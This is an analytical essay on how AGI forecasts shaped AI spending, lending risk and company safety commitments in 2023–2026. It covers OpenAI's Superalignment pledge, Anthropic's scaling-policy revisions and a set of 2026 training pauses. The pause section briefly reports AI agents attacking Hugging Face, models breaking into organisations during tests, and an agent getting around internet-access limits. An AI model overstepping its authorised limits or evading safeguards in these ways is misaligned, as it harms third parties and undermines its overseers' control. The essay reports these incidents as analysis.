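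But the growth may not last, and it was very uneven. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, while OpenAI's rose by about 18%. Adding Anthropic's revenue to Amazon's cloud sales also counts some money twice, because Anthropic uses some of what its customers spend to pay Amazon for computing power. Cahn seems to have been wrong about how much AI could earn in a year without AGI, but he may still be right about the largest plans, which nobody has yet built or paid for.

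Cahn also suggests that the boom could delay AGI. Companies are hiring researchers away from doctoral programmes, rewarding work that pays off within three years, and putting most of their money into one method. If AGI requires a new scientific idea, this may be the wrong way to look for it. Investors who were drawn in by a forecast and hoped to make it come true could then make it less accurate.

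### Who pays if AGI comes late

Until recently the large companies could pay for data centres with the cash their businesses produced. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies' operations brought in $144 billion more than they spent on capex. In the same period of 2026, they brought in only $1.3 billion more, according to Hisse.net's *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds over those nine months, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027 (LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026)).

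When a capability arrives later than expected, debt can pass some of the losses to people who never made a forecast. Suppose a company that rents out computing power spends $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion from lenders on a data centre, because an AI developer has agreed to use it. The developer expected a capability in 2028, but it doesn't arrive until 2031, and by then the developer has stopped paying. The lenders take the data centre and sell it for $4 billion. The builder loses its $2 billion and the lenders lose $4 billion. If those lenders are insurers or pension funds, some of the loss falls on people who have never heard of the developer.

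The sale can also hurt other borrowers, because it adds to the supply of second-hand chips and lowers their price. Other lenders may hold similar chips as security, and if they respond by refusing to renew loans, a data centre with paying customers could run out of money too. Lenders also have to be paid on fixed dates, so borrowing increases the risk Amodei described, that a delay of only a year could bankrupt a company.

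Borrowing by Meta or Alphabet is less dangerous, since either could repay its bondholders from advertising revenue even if its AI products failed. Meta had $82 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its shareholders would bear most of the cost of a mistake. The smaller companies that sell computing power are more exposed because they depend on long contracts with a few AI developers. Their bondholders increasingly doubt that those contracts will pay off, according to Hindustan Times. Large companies can also share the risk with other investors through separate projects. Meta is putting up 20% of the $41 billion cost of two developments in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease from 2028 and 2029, and other investors must provide the remaining $33 billion or so.

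Borrowing may also make spending more sensitive to AGI forecasts than it was between 2023 and 2026. When Zuckerberg could build with Meta's own cash, his view of the timeline mattered most. Bank of America estimates that the largest data centre companies could spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. They would have to raise the rest from investors who may expect AGI much later, or not think about it at all. Some investors already have doubts, since the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their October results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

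## How safety commitments were tied to forecasts and later revised

AI companies have made several safety promises that depend on when, or whether, a capability arrives. OpenAI tied one to a date and another to the chance that a rival would soon build AGI, while Anthropic tied its main promise to what its models could do in tests. Because the companies wrote these conditions down in advance, outsiders can compare them with what happened, which makes them useful evidence on the second causal claim, that timelines affect safety commitments.

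The table shows what an error in the forecast does to each kind of promise.

| Condition | The capability comes earlier than forecast | The capability comes later than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A date | The company is still partway through the work | The promise may run out before anyone needs it |
| A probability of near arrival | The estimate may never reach the trigger in time | The company acts on a false alarm |
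| A measured capability | The promise applies at once, but the safeguards may not be ready | The promise lies idle and costs little |

A company can apply a safety commitment tied to a measured capability without a forecast, but it may need one to meet the commitment on time, because safeguards take time to build. If a safeguard takes eighteen months to build and tests show only six months ahead that a model will need it, the company has to start building a year before those test results, and it needs a forecast to know when that is.

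### OpenAI's four-year pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI believed that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could arrive before the end of the decade. It aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning such a system within four years, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

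The words "to date" limited OpenAI's promise to a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured by 2023, so the company could keep the promise while giving safety a shrinking share of its chips. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, as Amodei says the industry's roughly does, that fifth would be about 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three.

People familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI hadn't come close to even that, and that its leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike had both left earlier that month, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products.

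OpenAI then closed the team, less than a year into its four-year plan. It told Bloomberg that it was integrating the researchers more deeply into its other work, and Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. That summer, OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant the 20% of computing power for safety efforts across the company. In the original announcement, though, it had said the computing power was for aligning superintelligence.

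The forecast probably contributed to this pledge, since OpenAI gave it as the reason for hurrying. Politics may have contributed too, since OpenAI announced the team about two weeks before it and six other companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. But the forecast wasn't enough to make OpenAI keep the pledge once other teams wanted the same chips. OpenAI never said it now expected superintelligence later, and public forecasts were mostly moving earlier at the time.

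### A better-than-even chance within two years

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety, and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that a race in the final stages would leave no time for precautions. It planned to settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

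Some current forecasts come close to the charter's threshold of a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, roughly what the charter means by AGI, will arrive before 2028. The top of that range is above one half, and the two-year window runs for most of a year after the forecast ends.

But their forecast covers every company, and the clause concerns a single rival. If there is a 65% chance that somebody builds AGI in time, a particular rival has a better-than-even chance of being the one to do it first only if

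0.65 × (chance that this rival is first) > 0.5

so OpenAI would have to be about 77% sure which company was going to win. Few people would give any company such a lead. The condition is much easier to meet if "success" includes finishing a few months after someone else, but OpenAI wrote the clause for a rival that gets there before it does. A company that expects to win the race itself has no reason to apply it.

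OpenAI does not appear to have said that any recent forecast triggers the clause. In a February 2023 essay on planning for AGI, it cited the clause as one of the ways its structure encouraged a good outcome. It came closest to joining a rival that November, when its board dismissed Altman and, according to press reports, asked Amodei about merging with Anthropic. He declined. As far as outsiders know, the board was responding to the crisis over Altman, not to an AGI forecast.

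A promise like this is hard to keep even with perfectly calibrated forecasts. If OpenAI acted whenever a rival's chance of building AGI within two years reached 50%, about half of those rivals would fail to do so. In 2018, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit, a false alarm would have meant giving up some of its research plans. Today it would mean abandoning customers, investors and several hundred billion dollars of planned computing capacity.

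### Safeguards to be defined later

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time, and ASL-3 covered the next step up in risk. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so by the time it reached ASL-3, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

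Anthropic's next set of rules was due whenever the next capability appeared, so the company did not have to write detailed rules for systems nobody had seen. This also deferred safety work without setting a date for it.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections after its evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete pointed out that the policy then in force didn't publicly define ASL-4, as the 2023 version had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the revision set capability thresholds for ASL-4. It did, but it lacked the "warning sign evaluations" included in the original promise, which were tests meant to show that a model was getting close to ASL-4.

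Anthropic changed the promise about seven months before it would have come due. Nothing in this history suggests that an AGI forecast prompted the change. Designing tests for a future system may have been harder than Anthropic expected in 2023. If Anthropic discovered this while preparing a release, it would also have been tempted to change the rule to avoid a delay. An outside reader can't tell which reason explains the change, partly because Anthropic discussed the removal only in a marked-up copy of the policy, not in its main list of changes.

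### Dropping the promise to pause

The larger change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the old policy as specifying the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each capability level and committing Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't provide them. The new policy drops the commitment to pause.

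In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest of four amendments it made by July, Anthropic justifies revising its commitments by arguing that if one company stops while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

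Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The forecast that led it to weaken a safety commitment was about how competitors would behave and included no date for AGI.

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy now lists the measures the company plans to take regardless of what other companies do, and separately lists the measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it can't commit to taking the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

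Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset at losing the sense that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". But he noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

Critics had two main replies. The first was that Anthropic's staff had described the policy very differently in private. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation, employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer promises and called it an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. He said Karnofsky was an exception, though another reader pointed out that Karnofsky had written a report in favour of "if-then commitments". The second reply, in *Anthropic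 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that if Anthropic gained recruits, goodwill or lighter regulation from people who relied on its promise to stop, it kept those benefits after withdrawing the promise.

It is hard to say how far money explains the change. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, sets the dropped written promise to stop beside Anthropic's rising valuation and its plans to sell shares. The timing is consistent with a financial motive, but also with Anthropic's stated reason being sincere, since a company with fast-growing sales has strong competitors. During the same months, Anthropic also voluntarily delayed a product. Amodei later wrote that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of its lead by doing so.

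### Goals with dates, and an escape clause at OpenAI

Anthropic replaced its strict promise to pause, which was tied to capability, with regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates. It describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments.

In February 2026 Anthropic set a roadmap goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its public bug bounty programme. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the work on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September.

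Anthropic assessed its own work, and the test covered only one kind of safeguard. Still, the dated goal was somewhat useful. Anthropic's planned measures for when AI dramatically speeds up AI research include similar work, and the company had finished this part a month before announcing that it had met that threshold.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out safeguards for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

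OpenAI's requirements apply until a rival does something reckless, whereas Anthropic adopts the industry-wide measures only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This difference matters most when nobody knows how careful a rival is, because OpenAI must still meet its own requirements while Anthropic doesn't have to go beyond its company plan. OpenAI also can't set its requirements aside merely because it forecasts bad behaviour, since its clause applies only after a rival has acted.

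### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

In Anthropic's July policy, the threshold for automated AI research makes a forecast part of a commitment about capability. The threshold is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to bring still greater acceleration.

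Doubling here means making two ordinary years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined 9-fold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

This makes the threshold sensitive to small differences in the estimate. METR used benchmark scores to estimate Anthropic's recent acceleration at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But if the same factor applied to this example, the yearly gain would be 9^1.9, or about 65-fold, and the ends of the interval would give 27-fold and about 470-fold. This range is too wide to show whether Anthropic was just below the threshold or far above it.

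Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic's account changed as it prepared to sell shares. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the amendment of 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it reported having "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

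The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said that the model didn't appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect". Including expected doublings makes sense because benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show a faster trend, the research that caused it is months old.

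Researchers were already arguing about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in the summer. In its August report, the company estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, according to Zinner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not crossed it. But METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interpreted METR's later findings as showing that Anthropic had.

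Anthropic also changed its definition of the threshold for automated AI research in the same year that it crossed that threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the update among the changes since its previous report.

The November determination is the most direct case so far of a capability forecast triggering a safety commitment. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it had METR redact its forecasts for future models. The stock market listing could also explain the timing. A company about to sell shares has strong legal reasons to disclose that it has crossed one of its own safety thresholds, even if it would otherwise have waited for better data.

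Anthropic plans a fairly modest response if the threshold is met. It would log and analyse all critical AI development, attempt ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and publish the results for outside review. It recommends much tougher measures for the industry, including a strong argument that even malicious insiders couldn't do catastrophic harm, and security that could probably withstand well-resourced attackers. Before 2026, reaching a threshold without adequate safeguards would have meant a pause.

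Just before the listing, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a statement on 18 November condemning the company for pursuing AI that can build its own successors. Its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. The institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, claimed that Anthropic's leaders warned the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage.

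### The same timeline on both sides

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He warned that in six to twelve months an AI leading a swarm of agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) summarises his proposal in three steps: companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

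Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, when Amodei already expected powerful AI within a few years. The company later called for restraint under much the same timeline, so the timeline alone can't explain the change in its position.

Amodei argues for slowing AI development but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That concern and his concern about losing control of the technology both become more urgent as the expected arrival of powerful AI gets closer.

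A small calculation shows why a near date doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a careful company and a rival are equally likely to build AGI first, and that the careful company's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's has a 30% chance. The overall risk is 25%. If the careful company pauses, its own risk falls to 10%, but its chance of being first falls to 30%:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24%

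The pause helps slightly. But if the rival's system has a 40% chance of catastrophe, the pause raises the overall risk from 30% to 31%. If both companies pause and each halves its own risk, the overall risk falls by half in either case.

All these figures assume that AGI arrives during the period in question. If there is only a 20% chance of that, every figure shrinks to a fifth, but the same choice is still better. An earlier date makes the decision matter more, but it could change which choice is better only indirectly, for example by leaving less time for later safety work or for regaining a lost lead. The main disagreement is over how dangerous the rival is and whether it would also slow down.

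This fits the public argument fairly well. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that would slow down. Zuckerberg had justified building faster by arguing that superintelligence might arrive early. In September, he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

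Other critics think Amodei wants too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example of safe behaviour, and that this encourages others to race too. He considers even the best current practice woefully inadequate. After reading the October prospectus, he had concluded that Anthropic would do nothing on its own to pace the frontier except admit evaluators, but a month later this proved too pessimistic.

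### What came before the pauses of 2026

If short timelines make companies more careful, companies should sometimes pause work because of what they expect to happen, not only because something has gone wrong. The table lists the main pauses of 2026.

| Announced | Company | What it held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training aimed at products, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July |
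| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models broke into three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Most other work with its strongest models that involved using tools | An agent in training got around limits on internet access |
| October and November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

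Most of these pauses followed incidents by days or weeks, and none followed the sharp change in AGI forecasts in April 2026. OpenAI's pauses came in quick succession after events it couldn't easily ignore. An attack on another company also brings lawyers, regulators and angry customers, so OpenAI would have had reasons to pause even if it didn't expect AGI until 2060.

On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. OpenAI was responding to a measured or suspected capability, which is how such a framework should work. But it did so less than three weeks after discovering that its agents had probably carried out the attack, which was itself evidence of what they could do.

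Anthropic's latest delay is the best candidate for a pause based on a forecast. Amodei said the company had postponed training by at least six weeks and that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training its next generation of models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems and is moving over 100 more employees to safety work.

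METR's findings and the new AGI dates of November can't have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed it in the prospectus of 26 October, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Anthropic's own forecasts might have caused it, since the company already had most of the data that METR was analysing. But the summer's incidents had exposed weaknesses in its security, even if none of them directly prompted the delay. Anthropic was also short of computing power for its customers that autumn, which made a large training run easier to postpone.

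The blog Tech Trenches also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin, which makes the delay hard to verify. It accepts that the schedule probably changed, since the delay was in the prospectus, but notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's essay, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

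Amodei announced a second measure that depends more clearly on a forecast. After training a new frontier model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. AI can't yet build its successors without people, but Amodei thinks it could "in the near future", and he wants the rule in place before then. He recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

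The 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic's research very little. Three of its unreleased models finished training between July and October, so this estimate assumes a new model every 60 days, each making research 20% faster than the last. With no wait, researchers would produce as much in 60 days with the new model as in 72 days with the old one. With a 14-day wait, they would produce 14 + 46 × 1.2, or about 69 days' worth, a loss of 4%. A 60-day wait would always keep them one model behind and reduce their output by 17%. Anthropic has therefore acted on its forecast where doing so slows it little, and has asked for a law to impose the more burdensome part on everyone.

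Expectations also seem to have influenced some safety work that involved no pause. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that the company had started the process with METR earlier in the year "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He was explaining the decision afterwards, and an outside assessment is also good publicity. But arranging one for publicity alone would have been risky, because METR could have reached conclusions that Anthropic disliked and had the right to disclose how much Anthropic redacted.

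The AI Futures Project moved its AGI forecasts to earlier dates in November, but this doesn't seem to have slowed OpenAI. According to a headline in Techkoll, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the revision. It had shelved the previous version in September because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. OpenAI may have fixed that problem before the launch. If so, it based its decision on how the model behaved and didn't see the new forecasts as a reason to wait.
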